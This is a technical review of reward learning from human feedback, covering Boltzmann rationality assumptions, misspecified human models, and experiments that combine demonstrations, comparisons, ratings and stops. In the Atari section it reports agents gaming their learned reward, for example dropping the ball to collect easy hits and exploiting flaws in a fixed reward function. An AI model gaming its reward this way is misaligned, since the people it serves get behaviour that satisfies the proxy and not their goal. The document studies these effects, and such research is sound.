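The first claim is that if a person always picks the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate (a reward that makes the observed choice as probable as possible) for any β̂. The proof uses the fact that the true reward ranks the chosen option at least as high as every alternative, and that multiplying the reward by β̂ does not change this ranking. However, it leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which also depends on the reward.

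This omission matters because the true reward may not be the most likely one, even after a correct answer. Suppose height and distance from the box matter equally, with weights of 0.71 each, and the person compares two paths that differ only by one unit of height. With β̂ = 1, the true reward gives the correct answer a probability of 67%, while a reward based on height alone gives it 73%. Still, whatever β̂ is, one optimal answer to a comparison can at most halve the true reward's odds against another reward, because the true reward always gives that answer a probability of at least 50%.

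The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases. At β̂ = 0, every reward explains the choice equally well, so the learner's belief stays at the prior. As β̂ goes to infinity, the learner rules out every reward under which another option would have been better. For example, suppose the learner knows that one of two paths is better by one unit and initially considers each equally likely to be the better one. If the person picks the low path, the probability that the low path is better rises to 73% if the learner assumes β̂ = 1, and to over 99% if it assumes β̂ = 5.

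The third proposition concerns mistakes. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by a gap g, then

P(choice | true reward, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂ · g)

because the denominator contains at least the term for the best option. The likelihood of the true reward therefore falls exponentially with β̂.

Suppose that the low path really is one unit better, and the learner compares this hypothesis with a rival one under which height doesn't matter. The learner needs a certain number of correct answers to make up for each mistake:

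| Assumed β̂ | Effect of a correct answer on the odds of the truth | Effect of a mistake | Correct answers needed per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.05 | × 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1 | × 1.46 | × 0.54 | 1.6 |
| 10 | × 2 | ÷ 11,000 | 13.4 |

A person whose real β is 1 gives about 2.7 correct answers per mistake. That is enough for the first two learners to reach the right reward, but the third, whose β̂ is ten times too high, assigns more and more probability to height being irrelevant. The learner with β̂ = 0.1 needs about five times as many answers as the one with β̂ = 1. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate of β.

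The rule stops helping when errors are biased in one direction. If the person picks the worse path 60% of the time because part of it is out of view, every positive β̂ eventually leads to the wrong conclusion, and a lower value only delays it. Fitting β to data cannot always fix this. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it did not help with optimistic demonstrators.

A low guess for β can also do harm when the learner combines feedback types, though with one type a wrong β can be harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β still recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because the error only multiplies the reward by a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling. This result is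 compatible with the danger of overestimating β because it assumes that the learner sees the person's complete policy and can choose any scale for the reward, while Ghosal and colleagues fix the scale and use a handful of answers.

With two feedback types, one constant may not be enough. Suppose height and distance from the box both have a weight of 1, the comparisons vary only in height, and the demonstrations vary only in distance from the box. The person's β is 1 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the learner assumes 1 for both. Even with unlimited data, it will infer a weight of 1 for height and 0.1 for distance. If it assumes 0.1 for both, it will infer 10 and 1, so the ratio is just as wrong. Each feedback type covers the feature the other misses, which is the usual argument for fusion, but this also means that neither can correct the other's scale. The learner needs the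 right ratio between the two values of β, and guessing low on both does not provide it.

### Why demonstrations come first, and what that assumes

The theorem of Bıyık and colleagues that questions chosen after the demonstrations are at least as informative as questions chosen before them has a short proof. It splits the total information about the reward weights into two parts:

I(weights; demonstrations) + I(weights; answers, given the demonstrations)

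Here I is mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty. The first part is the same in either order. The second part is at least as large when the robot sees the demonstrations before choosing its questions, because it can still ask any question it would have asked without them and may find a better one. For example, if the demonstrations have made clear that the gripper should reach the goal, the robot can ask about height instead.

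The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **Passive demonstrations.** The robot's questions must not influence what the person demonstrates. If people demonstrate differently after seeing the robot's options, the first part depends on the order.
- **Independent answers.** Any joint posterior assumes these too.
- **A correct choice model.** The robot calculates information with its own Boltzmann model, including the assumed β for demonstrations.
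- **Good planning.** The proof is straightforward for one question. For a series, the robot picks each question greedily, without considering the ones that follow, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that greedy information gain has no theoretical guarantee.

The third assumption is the weak point with real people. If the demonstrations wrongly suggest that height is unimportant, and the robot gives them too much weight, it will estimate that questions about height are uninformative and may never ask the one that would expose the error. An overconfident robot also stops too early, because the method ends the session when the best remaining question is expected to provide too little information to justify asking it. A low β for demonstrations, such as the 0.02 that Bıyık and colleagues use, gives some protection because it keeps the initial belief broad.

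The theorem also assumes that the robot will collect demonstrations at some point. It does not show that they are worth the person's time, and Ghosal and colleagues construct a small example where they may not be. The reward can vary along N directions, and along each one a few extreme options reveal a lot about the person's goal while many milder options reveal less. A demonstrator can pick any option, and an unreliable one will often pick something uninformative, whereas a comparison can offer just the two extremes. With one direction, comparisons are more informative at every level of rationality. With many directions, the robot may well ask about the wrong one, and demonstrations can be more informative if the person is reliable enough.

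### When a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues give an example in which a short-sighted person in a gridworld goes to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. In their simulations, learners that made this wrong assumption inferred the reward far less accurately than learners that knew about the person's irrationality.

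Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the assumed ones, and error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

The discouraging result applies to any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations. However small a divergence from the model we allow, there is a possible person who stays within it in every state and yet leads the learner to a squared error of more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by making the exact actions in the data much more likely, but only under the true reward. Each change covers such a small range of actions that the overall divergence barely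 changes. They point out that this construction is adversarial, and that it would be a strange coincidence for a real person's biases to fall at exactly the recorded actions.

The encouraging result requires strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

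With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the typical distance from the true parameters is at most 0.2. To halve this limit, the modeller has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

Log-concavity roughly means that an action that loses its appeal as a parameter rises cannot regain it later. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three gridworld that violates this condition. Moving up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A person who moves up therefore gives evidence for two separate ranges, and a small modelling error could lead the learner to infer the wrong one.

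They also show that the divergence is at most proportional to a person's error about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world. The constants are too large for these limits to be useful in practice. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. Even between a person who always takes the same action and a model that picks among the five at random, the divergence is only 1.6.

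Their experiments were more reassuring than these numbers. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, treated that policy as the true human, and gradually moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards it. The reward error fell as the model improved. But the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and its model moved straight towards the correct one, which researchers can't arrange when they don't know how people behave.

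Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They extend the framework from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) and measure reward error with a STARC distance, which is zero only if two rewards rank all policies the same way. They show that a modelling error is tolerable for a Boltzmann learner exactly when the person behaves as a perfect Boltzmann chooser would with a slightly different reward.

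Most small changes in behaviour do not meet this condition. No continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small reward error whenever the person's policy is close to the predicted one. Suppose a person with β = 1 is nearly indifferent between two paths. If the low path is better by 0.001, they pick it 50.025% of the time. If it is worse by 0.001, they pick it 49.975% of the time. These policies are almost identical, but the rewards are opposites, and the STARC distance does not depend on how weak the preference is. Here the mistake would do the person very little harm. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that STARC distances are strict and that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

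Their results on discounting are harder to dismiss. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The reason is potential shaping, a change to the reward function that never affects behaviour under the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose such a change adds a reward of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 10 for every later step spent there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for staying forever total 990, which cancels the reward for entering, so the change doesn't affect the decision to enter. With 0.98, the penalties total only 490, so the change adds 500 to the value of entering. The same behaviour can therefore imply very different rewards under two almost equal discount factors. A similar result holds for any error about how actions affect the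 world.

Hong and colleagues proved that errors in the human model have proportionate effects, and Skalse and Abate proved that they can be arbitrarily harmful. The results differ because they make different assumptions about which rewards the learner can consider. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. They also assume strong log-concavity, which rules out changes to the reward that do not affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that the first assumption fails in most real cases and that the second is hard to check. Their own results on discounting and dynamics rely on rewards that can contain arbitrary shaping. They suggest that a restricted set of rewards might avoid the problem if it contains the true one. A robot arm whose reward uses three known features may therefore be fairly safe, while a neural network that can assign any value to any state is much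 less protected.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification. The Boltzmann model tolerates several kinds, so it has an advantage even when neither assumption describes people correctly.

Recent work has found further cases on both sides. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies comparisons when the learner has an imperfect estimate of the hidden state. With suitable tuning, the resulting bias falls roughly with the square root of the estimation error, so a small estimation error causes only a fairly small bias. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning which of several options is best. When the observer misjudged how uncertain this person was at the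 start, the error was largest early on and generally shrank with more data. An error remained when the observer assumed the wrong choice rule, even with the exact choice probabilities.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is wrong only in certain situations. A limited number of questions may not be enough to tell apart two possible rewards that differ only in those situations. The difficulty depends on how common the situations are, how biased the feedback is in them, and how much the two rewards differ.

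A second feedback type can help if the bias does not affect it. Ghosal and colleagues note that a person who misjudges how a robot will respond to the controls will give poor demonstrations but can still compare two finished trajectories correctly. The learner benefits only if it can tell which type to trust, and it generally cannot tell from behaviour alone because many combinations of reward and bias predict the same actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues similarly use known rewards to estimate β. Both methods assume that people make the same errors when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own.

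## Experiments that used only simulated humans

Experiments with only simulated humans mostly test fusion on feedback with random, independent errors, which is the easiest case for it. Fusion worked on some tasks, but on others a single well-chosen feedback type did as well or better.

### Six feedback types, one at a time

Metz and colleagues compared six feedback types on ten tasks. Six tasks require a simulated body to walk, run, hop or swim in MuJoCo, one uses a robot arm, and three involve driving in traffic. For each task and feedback type, they collected feedback on 10,000 clips or clusters, trained a reward model on it, and then trained an agent to maximize the learned reward. They repeated this with five separately generated datasets.

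With error-free feedback, agents trained on some feedback types matched the expert policies on three tasks. On other tasks, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents trained on feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were best on Swimmer. Ordinary comparisons had no general advantage, and Metz and colleagues present this as a challenge to the common view that comparisons are the best kind of feedback. The result for descriptions is harder to apply, because people could hardly supply them in this form.

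The ranking also depends on the amount of feedback. With less feedback, performance dropped less for comparisons than for ratings and descriptions. Metz and colleagues warn that this test was imperfect because they drew the smaller sets from the full ones, so the rating bins and clusters were still based on all the data.

Descriptions were the feedback type most robust to noise. For ratings and comparisons, the correlation between the learned and true rewards fell more steeply. One possible reason is that a description gives a value for a single kind of situation, while a rating gives one number for up to 50 steps, and the learner has to work out which steps account for that number. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly flips the labels of nearly equal pairs, so the model learns mainly from pairs with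 a clear difference. They ran only three seeds per noise level, so some of these improvements may be due to chance.

These results do not show which feedback type is most reliable when people give it, because Metz and colleagues chose the noise scales to be comparable across types without fitting them to human errors. A real person might rate consistently but steer badly, or the reverse.

### Averaging six reward models

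Metz and colleagues combined the feedback types by standardizing each reward model's output with a running mean and standard deviation, then averaging the results. Standardizing removes much of the difference in scale that makes plain averages hard to interpret. A second version gave less weight to a reward model when its sub-models disagreed.

The experiments covered two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the ensemble matched the best single feedback type and clearly beat the average of the single types. On Walker2d, it performed at or below that average, even though it used six sets of feedback and each single model used only one. Much of that feedback overlapped, however, because demonstrations and corrections contain the same expert trajectories.

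Metz and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty estimates were badly calibrated. Better calibration would help with random errors, but a reward model trained on consistently biased feedback can have sub-models that all give the same wrong answer. Weighting by disagreement would then give the biased source more influence.

An earlier pilot suggests that which feedback types are combined matters more than how many. It tested five types in HalfCheetah, with feedback on single steps and four training runs per condition. Every pair that left out corrections, the worst type, scored higher than either of its types alone. Combinations of three types also did much better without corrections. But Metz and colleagues knew that corrections were the worst type because they could score each agent with the true reward, which someone training a robot for a real user can't do.

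### One reward function for four feedback types

MAVRL, the learner of Baur and colleagues, instead fits one reward function to all the feedback at once. In each gridworld, the full set of feedback contained one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. For Lunar Lander, it contained 32 demonstrations and 256 pieces of each other type. The scores below are averages over ten runs, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward:

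| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Gridworld with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Gridworld with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
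| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

In the three gridworlds, using all the feedback types together worked better than using any one alone. Maps of the learned rewards suggest that this was because each type filled gaps left by the others. Demonstrations gave precise values along the expert's path but left the rest of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could give too high a value to squares that the agent often passed through. Ratings showed where the goal was, and stops showed which areas were dangerous.

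The full set lost this advantage outside the gridworlds, where it tied with ratings on CartPole, came slightly behind three of the single types on Acrobot, and scored 22 points less than demonstrations alone on Lunar Lander. In the results of Baur and colleagues, the full set beat every single type on three of the six tasks, although a summary for general readers on the conference website states that combining types "reliably beat using any single type alone".

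In Lunar Lander, adding ratings or stops to the 32 demonstrations lowered the score from 115.7 to about 105, and adding comparisons lowered it to 75.6. The extra feedback came from a simulated human whose errors the learner modelled correctly, so in theory it should not have lowered the score on average. The drop probably came from the approximations in the learner or from training the policy, but Baur and colleagues do not identify the cause.

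*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* reports a similar pattern for a different learner, LEOPARD, again without human participants. Demonstrations alone gave the best results on Lunar Lander and Ant. Comparisons plus demonstrations were best on Half Cheetah, and a mixture that also included examples of failure was best on Cliff Walking. Mixtures used only a share of the usual amount of each feedback type, so they had no advantage in data. When given comparisons and demonstrations, LEOPARD beat two earlier methods of combining them on all four tasks.

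The success of demonstrations on Lunar Lander may not carry over to human demonstrators. In both papers, the demonstrator was a policy trained on the true reward. People who played the game for Hong and colleagues tended to misjudge gravity and crash.

Baur and colleagues also compared their learner with averaging on four of the tasks:

| Task | Best single type | Averaged reward models | One joint model |
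|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 84.1 | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Sparse rewards | 95.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Trap | 78.3 | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Averaging did worse than the best single type on all four, although the difference with sparse rewards is tiny. Together with the Walker2d result, this is fairly good evidence against averaging separately trained reward models by default. In the gridworlds, the joint model also did about as well as a sampling method that approximates the posterior more directly, and it took about 5 seconds to train, compared with about 155 for the sampler.

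### The same total amount of feedback

Baur and colleagues tested how much of the full set's advantage came from its extra data by fixing the total amount of feedback at 64 pieces in the gridworlds, down from 385 in the full set, and at 256 on Lunar Lander, down from 800.

| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | ratings, 61.6 | demonstrations and ratings, 99.1 | 61.9 |
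| Sparse rewards | comparisons, 70.0 | demonstrations and ratings, 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Trap | comparisons, 74.5 | comparisons and ratings, 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Lunar Lander | demonstrations, 115.7 | demonstrations and ratings, 101.4 | 112.4 |

In two of the three gridworlds, a single informative feedback type beat all four types together, and in the third they performed equally well. Pairs of types did better, and in two of the gridworlds they did much better than any single type. So combining types can help more than extra data, but splitting a small budget four ways left too little feedback of the useful types. The Acrobot and CartPole results don't show whether combining types helps, because nearly every combination scored close to 100.

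Small differences between gridworld scores are not very reliable. On the cliff task, 64 ratings gave a score of 41.1 in the first experiment and 61.6 in this one, where the standard error was about 12.

The test also gave combinations help that they would not get in practice. For each one, a search of 125 to 200 trials chose how to divide the feedback budget among the types and set the training parameters, scoring each trial by the true return of the resulting policy. That return is not available with a real user. Single types had no division to optimize. On Lunar Lander, the full set scored 112.4 with 256 well-divided pieces of feedback and only 93.5 with 800, so the division and tuning seem to matter more than the amount.

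Counting pieces is a crude way to equalize feedback, because a demonstration counts as one piece, like a single rating, but contains many actions. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, an analysis with five error-free pieces of each type found that demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions and stops the fewest. The feedback was sampled, so the analysis does not show whether a person could produce five good demonstrations or how long that would take.

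### Accurate rewards and good behaviour

A more accurate reward function does not reliably produce a better agent. Metz and colleagues found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was only weakly related to the return of the agent trained on it. On Humanoid, agents came close to expert performance with poorly correlated rewards, particularly those learned from demonstrations. Agents did badly on Ant even though the correlation was high.

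Baur and colleagues' results include an even clearer example. On the cliff task, reward functions learned from ratings and from stops had the same average EPIC distance from the true reward, 0.593, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The policies trained on them scored 41.1 and 84.1, respectively. The policy trained with the full set of feedback types scored 100, although the correlation between its learned reward and the true reward was only about 0.54.

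There are several possible explanations. A reward function needs to rank only the behaviours that matter for finding a good policy, so it can be wrong about many others. Unlike EPIC, the correlations that Metz and colleagues use do not remove potential shaping, so harmless shaping can lower them. Conversely, a reward that is accurate on recorded clips can be wrong about behaviour the agent discovers later. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their learned rewards are well defined only for trajectories like those in the datasets.

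The choice of score matters for claims about fusion because EPIC distance and policy performance can favour different feedback types. In the gridworld with sparse rewards, comparisons plus ratings had the lowest EPIC distance of all combinations, but their policy scored only 82.3, compared with 95.0 for demonstrations alone.

Baur and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards still worked in changed environments. They made actions less reliable in two gridworlds, altered the proportions of the Acrobot pendulum, and added wind and stronger gravity to Lunar Lander. They then trained new policies, keeping each learned reward fixed. In the gridworlds and Acrobot, performance declined more slowly with rewards learned from the full set of feedback types than with those learned from a single type. On Lunar Lander, rewards learned from demonstrations alone still performed better than those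 learned from the full set.

### When feedback is noisier than the learner assumes

In their robustness test, Baur and colleagues made comparisons and demonstrations almost random, ratings noisier and stops slower, while the learner kept its old assumptions. They used the same amounts of feedback as in the main gridworld experiments. Each cell shows the scores for the cliff, sparse-reward and trap tasks, in that order:

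| Type with extra errors | That type alone | All four types |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 46.9 / 20.0 / 43.0 | 90.3 / 90.0 / 91.9 |
| Demonstrations | 15.0 / 9.9 / 43.0 | 38.1 / 50.0 / 73.0 |
| Ratings | 29.6 / 30.0 / 35.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Stops | 29.0 / 20.0 / 46.1 | 100.0 / 90.0 / 100.0 |
| All four at once | – | 43.2 / 50.0 / 53.8 |

With corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, the full set kept at least 90% of its original performance on every grid. With corrupted demonstrations, it kept only 38% on the cliff task and 50% with sparse rewards, but 77% on the trap task. On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, corrupting all four types lowered performance about as much as corrupting the demonstrations alone.

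The percentages are less precise than they look. With sparse rewards, the standard errors match those of ten runs that each scored either 100 or 0, so a score of 90 probably means nine successes out of ten, and 50 means five. The difference between those two scores could be chance on its own, but the larger effect on the cliff task makes it more convincing.

The full set contained only one demonstration, yet that almost random walk was enough to spoil the effect of 384 other pieces of feedback. This happened largely because the learner treats demonstrations as highly reliable. It assumes a β of 10 for them, so an action that loses 0.5 units of long-run reward makes the true reward function up to 148 times less likely, and a random walk contains many such actions. Mistakes in comparisons have a smaller effect. If two clips differ by 0.1 per step, the learner's model gives the wrong answer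 a 38% probability, so a mistake makes the true reward function only slightly less likely.

Discarding the bad demonstration would have been better here. Comparisons and ratings alone scored 91.9, 82.3 and 90.0 in the main experiment, well above the full set of feedback that included a bad demonstration. Baur and colleagues note that a learner could estimate the noise levels instead of assuming them, but they kept the levels fixed in this test.

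Estimating noise would not correct directional errors, which the experiment did not cover. Three of the changes only add randomness, and the slower stops are directional but do not suggest a different goal. No test had demonstrations that consistently conflicted with comparisons, as would happen if someone always steered far around the trap but preferred the shorter path when comparing two finished runs.

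### The case for simulation and its limits

Researchers could hardly run experiments of this size without simulated humans. The experiments used ten tasks and six feedback types, with five datasets of 10,000 pieces of feedback for each combination, or three million pieces in total. At ten seconds each, people would need more than 8,000 hours to provide them. Metz and colleagues estimate that all their experiments take about 500 hours to reproduce on a single four-GPU machine.

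Simulation also gives researchers enough control to isolate a cause more cleanly than any study with people could. Baur and colleagues could make one demonstration almost random, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the damage against a known true reward.

In 2023, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues accepted these advantages in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* and argued that synthetic feedback should be a core part of testing, but that it is not enough. Simulated humans do not get tired, distracted or confused about the task, and they do not find some feedback types harder than others. The last point is especially relevant to fusion because a program produces a demonstration as easily as a rating, so a simulation cannot show whether a person's next five minutes would be better spent on one or the other.

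Metz and colleagues agree with much of this. They call error-free human feedback a very strong assumption and suspect that their noise model understates human error, because real people also misclick or misunderstand when the answer is obvious. On the project's website, they describe adding real human feedback as a next step.

On the cliff task, the ranking of learners changed with the quality of the demonstration. Learning from all four feedback types together scored 100 when the demonstration was good and 38.1 when it was bad, while learning from comparisons alone scored 59.2. The advantage of combining types therefore depended on how well one demonstration fitted the learner's assumptions. A simulation whose errors differ from people's can thus rank learners wrongly, as well as getting their exact scores wrong. Only data from people can show how well human demonstrations fit the learner's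 assumptions.

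## Demonstrations combined with comparisons, tested on simulated and real people

Two projects have combined demonstrations with comparisons and collected some of the feedback from real people. Both report that the combination works, but each used people in only some of its conditions, so fewer of their claims have been tested with real participants than with simulated humans.

### Nine Atari games

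In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. An expert game tester supplied three to nine episodes of demonstrations per game, or roughly 12 to 84 minutes of play. Each comparison was between two 1.7-second clips. In most runs a scripted oracle compared the clips by game score, and in the others human contractors judged them.

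| Set-up | Where the reward function comes from | Who compared the clips |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | no reward function, the agent imitates the tester | nobody |
| Comparisons only | comparisons | oracle |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | comparisons | oracle or contractors |
| The same, plus automatic labels | comparisons and demonstrations | oracle |

The demonstrations train the reward function only through the automatic labels. The program makes these labels by pairing each clip from the agent's first attempts with a random clip of the tester and marking the tester's clip as better. Without these labels, the demonstrations still teach the agent how to play, and so influence which clips are compared, but the reward function depends on the comparisons alone. The contractors worked only on runs without automatic labels, so the study has no reward function trained on both demonstrations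 and human comparisons.

The budgets were 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. The largest takes about nine hours at the 750 comparisons per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Contractors worked with the two largest budgets.

| Game | Tester's average score | Adding demonstrations to oracle comparisons | Contractors compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | no clear effect | better |
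| Breakout | 38 | no clear effect | worse |
| Enduro | 641 | harmful | similar |
| Hero | 71,023 | very helpful | similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | very helpful | worse |
| Pong | −8 | no clear effect | worse |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | very helpful | similar |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | very helpful | similar |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | possibly harmful | similar |

Demonstrations were most useful in games where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, probably because so many clips contain no points. In Q*bert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

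In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, imitating the tester held the agents back, because every trained agent outscored the tester. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the imitation, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge. The automatic labels had a similar weakness. They helped in the three games with the hardest exploration but lowered scores in Breakout, where the tester never used the best tactic, digging a tunnel to send the ball behind the wall.

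Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score. They made this estimate by converting oracle labels into hours, which assumes that a contractor's label is as useful as an oracle's.

### When contractors replaced the oracle

In five games, it made little difference who compared the clips. The contractors' labels produced a better agent in Beamrider and a clearly worse one in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

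Random mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors got 5% to 10% of their labels wrong. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the oracle's labels at these rates, scores fell little in most games but dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Tests using a simulated human with random errors would therefore have shown a problem in that game, but probably not in Breakout or Pong.

The contractors' other errors were systematic. In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. They meant to encourage it, but this trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that made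 no progress.

Rewarding a good hit is sensible if a point usually follows. Potential shaping, described earlier, does this safely because it takes the bonus back when the agent loses its good position. The reward function apparently learned from the contractors' labels to give the bonus without taking it back. Even so, the Pong agent improved significantly when the contractors gave more labels.

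Whether these were errors depends on the goal. A contractor who dislikes seeing the character die may be expressing a real preference. Ibarz and colleagues scored the agent by the game's points but told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, so the low scores reflect both mistakes and a difference in aims.

The human and simulated tests were also not run under quite the same conditions. Ibarz and colleagues ran three training runs per condition with the oracle, but only one human run per game with the full budget. The oracle labelled new clips after every 100,000 training steps, while the contractors did so about every six hours, or 1.2 million steps. This delay could matter because, in a separate experiment, agents trained on a finished reward function, with no new labels, learned to exploit its flaws in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

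The most important missing condition is human comparisons without demonstrations, so we don't know whether demonstrations still help when people compare the clips. Christiano and colleagues had trained agents on contractors' comparisons alone in 2017, but with a different learning algorithm, which had a large effect. With comparisons only, the 2018 agent scored 1,600 in Enduro and 3,000 in Beamrider, while the 2017 agent scored 0 and 10,000 with a similar number of labels. Comparing the two papers therefore can't isolate the effect of demonstrations.

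### DemPref in simulation

DemPref, which starts from demonstrations and then asks for comparisons, first appeared in Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Bıyık and colleagues repeated those experiments in their 2020 paper and added new ones. Across the two papers, people took part in two of the six tests:

| Question | Simulated humans | Real participants |
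|---|---|---|
| Does a demonstration speed up learning from comparisons? | yes, on three tasks | not tested |
| Is a demonstration plus comparisons better than demonstrations alone? | budgets chosen to give a tie | yes, 15 people on one task |
| Should the demonstration come first? | yes, by a small margin on four tasks | not tested |
| Does it help to choose questions that people can answer confidently? | yes, on four tasks | yes, 15 people on two tasks and 12 on another |
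| Is it better to rank several trajectories than to pick the best? | yes, on two tasks | not tested |
| Can the robot tell when to stop asking? | yes, on four tasks | not tested |

The main simulation used Lunar Lander, a simulated Fetch arm, and a highway driving task called Driver. The experimenters set the true weights by hand, and a planner given these weights produced the demonstrations. The simulated human then answered comparisons according to the Boltzmann rule.

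With one demonstration, the learner needed ten comparisons to reach an alignment that, without one, took 30 comparisons on Driver, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Fetch. One demonstration from the planner therefore replaced 20, 25 and 10 comparisons, respectively. Both papers describe runs of 25 comparisons, so the figures 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extrapolation.

Three demonstrations were better than one on Lunar Lander and, at first, on Driver. On Fetch, three were worse than one but still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are much harder to provide on Fetch, so the extra ones made the learner more confident in a wrong belief. However, the planner made these demonstrations from the true weights, and the explanation would be more natural if people had steered the arm.

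The planner may have produced poor demonstrations for the Fetch arm. Planning for an arm with many joints is a hard optimization problem, and a planner can settle on a mediocre movement because every small change makes it worse. Its demonstrations varied in quality even on the easier tasks, where Palan and colleagues generated 100 of them and picked the best and worst for another experiment. If so, the Fetch result reflects a weak planner and does not show how well people demonstrate.

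The published formula suggests another possible cause. Starting from a uniform prior, both papers give the belief after n demonstrations as

b(ω) ∝ exp(β · ω · [Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξₙ)])

This leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, so the learner never compares the demonstration with what the arm could have done instead. It favours weights that point in the same direction as the demonstration's features.

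Suppose the true weights are −0.6 for distance to the goal and 0.8 for distance to the box, and the average distances in a perfect demonstration are 0.2 and 0.4. The formula favours weights proportional to 0.2 and 0.4. The goal weight is then positive, as if the person wanted the arm to stay away from the goal, and the alignment with the true weights is only 0.45. If a typical movement has average distances of 0.5 and 0.3, the full rule would favour weights roughly proportional to the differences, −0.3 and 0.1. Both signs are right, and the alignment is 0.82.

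One such demonstration is still better than a uniform prior, whose average alignment is zero. Three demonstrations triple the exponent, so the comparisons have more to correct. This explanation matches the pattern on Fetch, but it is a conjecture, because the size of the effect depends on how the program scales the features. A low β limits the harm. Palan and colleagues list a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons, the same 1-to-50 ratio as in the later paper.

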